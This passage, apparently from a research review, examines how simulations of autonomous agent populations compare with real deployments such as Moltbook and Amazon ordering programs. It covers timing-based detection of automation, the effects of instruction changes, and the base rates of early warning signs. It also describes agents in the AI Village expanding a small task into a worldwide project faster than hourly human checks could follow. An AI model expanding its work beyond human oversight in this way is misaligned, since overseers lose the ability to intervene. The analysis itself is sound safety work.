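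*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting is a sign of automation but objects that irregular posting does not prove that a person was involved. An agent may respond to a mention, run into a limit on requests, or wake up and decide not to post. The effect of not posting is easy to calculate. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, then

V = √(1 − p)

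An agent that posts on half of its wakings has a V of 0.71, and only agents that post on more than three-quarters of their wakings have a V below 0.5. Many autonomous agents could therefore fall in the middle group. An interruption can push V above 1, which skipped posts alone cannot do. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, ten times before a shutdown and ten times after it, with a 48-hour gap in between. Its V is about 1.6 unless the calculation leaves out the long gap. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours during the period Li studied.

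Zerhoudi and colleagues provide further evidence that irregular timing is not a reliable sign of human control. Among the 100 most active agents still running at the end, 99 acted irregularly, many in bursts with less than a second between actions, too fast for a person to type. Li's 54.8% therefore probably includes many automated agents, although Li used only posts and these figures include comments. The doubt about the viral posts remains because a security flaw had let people post as any agent. If researchers check a simulation against Moltbook, some of the behaviour they compare it with may have come from people.

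### What happened when the instructions changed

Moltbook's operators changed the instructions several times, which let Zerhoudi and colleagues compare the population before and after. The table shows four of the six changes they examined.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts that receive a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
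| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | Actions on the first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post just because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

The first row suggests that a change in the activation schedule altered the whole population. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that agents that checked in more often wrote new posts faster than others could comment on them. But the comparison covers the seven days before the change, which include the shutdown, and the site was growing quickly, so the schedule may explain only part of the drop.

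Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that firm limits and explicit steps in the checklist change behaviour, while general advice does not. The limits on new agents support this conclusion, but the March checklist fits it less well. The checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the first priority, yet the share of threads in which the original poster took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%, with only four days of data after the change. The advice not to post without a reason, which is not a firm limit, coincided with a 50% drop in daily posts.

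For a tester, the size of these shifts matters more than their exact causes. A simulation built with January's instructions would no longer have matched the population in March.

### A forecast checked against real orders

The clearest comparison between a simulated population and a real one comes from Amazon and involves no language models. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas et al., 2026) studies programs that each order stock for one product and all share the same limited capacity for receiving goods. A planner announces a cost for using that capacity, and each program responds based on its own stock and expected demand.

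The researchers trained a forecasting model only on simulated runs and compared its forecasts with the real amount of goods arriving in an operational study. They tested three methods, with and without a correction based on early real observations. The figures are average errors as a percentage of the real amount.

| Forecasting method | Normal operation | Normal, corrected | Capacity target cut by 20% | Cut, corrected |
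|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast that takes account of the mix of products | 15.2% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 6.9% |
| Separate forecasts for each product, added up | 16.4% | 20.1% | 13.3% | 16.2% |
| One forecast from overall totals | 22.8% | 21.0% | 18.1% | 13.8% |

The best method was useful without any real data to correct it, and adding a few early observations cut its error by over a third. This is good evidence that a simulation can predict the total behaviour of a real population.

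It is much weaker evidence about emergent failures. Before correction, adding up separate forecasts was nearly as accurate as the best method, so the total contained little that could not be seen in the programs individually. This is expected, because each program decides without regard to the others once the planner has announced the cost. A charging station where each robot's claim changes what the next one finds would be a harder test. The researchers also checked only the forecasts of total use, not whether the costs their method recommends would keep orders within capacity in the real system.

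### Does every new population need new runs?

If Bedau is right that weakly emergent behaviour can be derived only by simulation, testers cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a result carries over to a new population. Changing the model, the mix of agents or the checklist changes the steps that produce the behaviour, so testers have to simulate them again. Any test run before deployment will still leave out some details of the deployed system.

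Some questions have shortcuts, however. Wu and colleagues point out that formulas can often describe populations whose members all follow the same simple rule. Suppose 30 of 100 agents prefer A and 70 prefer B, and at each step a randomly chosen agent copies another agent's preference.

1. The chance that a B agent copies an A agent is 70/100 × 30/99.
2. The chance that an A agent copies a B agent is 30/100 × 70/99, which is the same.
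3. The expected share of A therefore stays at 30% for the whole run.
4. Every run ends with either all A or all B, so 30% of runs must end with all A.

Finding this out doesn't require a simulation, although the formula doesn't identify which runs those will be. The formula also depends on the rule being correct, and it would have failed for the Llama 3 agents in the naming game because they did more than copy each other.

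A forecasting model can also save a tester from running each new population in full, but only within the range of populations where somebody has checked it. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of ordering programs, the best method's error stayed at roughly 10% when the product mix changed moderately, but rose when it changed a lot. An average error of 10% also doesn't show whether the model would predict a rare gridlock, so the tester still needs runs that can reach one.

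### Ruling out failures or watching for them

Simulation cannot certify that a deployed system is free of a failure, because every difference between the simulator and the deployed system changes the conditions under which the runs were clean. It can show that a failure is possible, but sometimes the simulator itself causes the failure, as one of the conflict rules did in Chen and colleagues' doorway simulation. A simulated failure is therefore a reason to check whether the deployed system has the same conflict rule and the same delays.

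A more hopeful view is that operators can use simulations to learn which early signs to watch for after deployment. The corrected forecasts at Amazon offer some support for this, since a little early data from the real system greatly improved a prediction from simulation.

Warning signs are less reliable than they look when failures are rare. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of runs that end in gridlock and in 5% of runs that do not, and that gridlock occurs in 1% of runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 90 give a correct warning and 495 give a false one, so only about 15% of warnings are correct. That may be accurate enough for a minor response, such as slowing the robots down for a minute, but such a warning is a poor reason to shut down a warehouse.

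The sign also has to come early enough to act on. In the AI Village, agents took five minutes to turn an idea for a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules and an analytics dashboard. A person who checked once an hour would have seen only the result. When three robots claim the same charging slot, the conflict is over in 11 seconds, so only an automatic rule, such as refusing any claim based on an old observation, could be applied in time.
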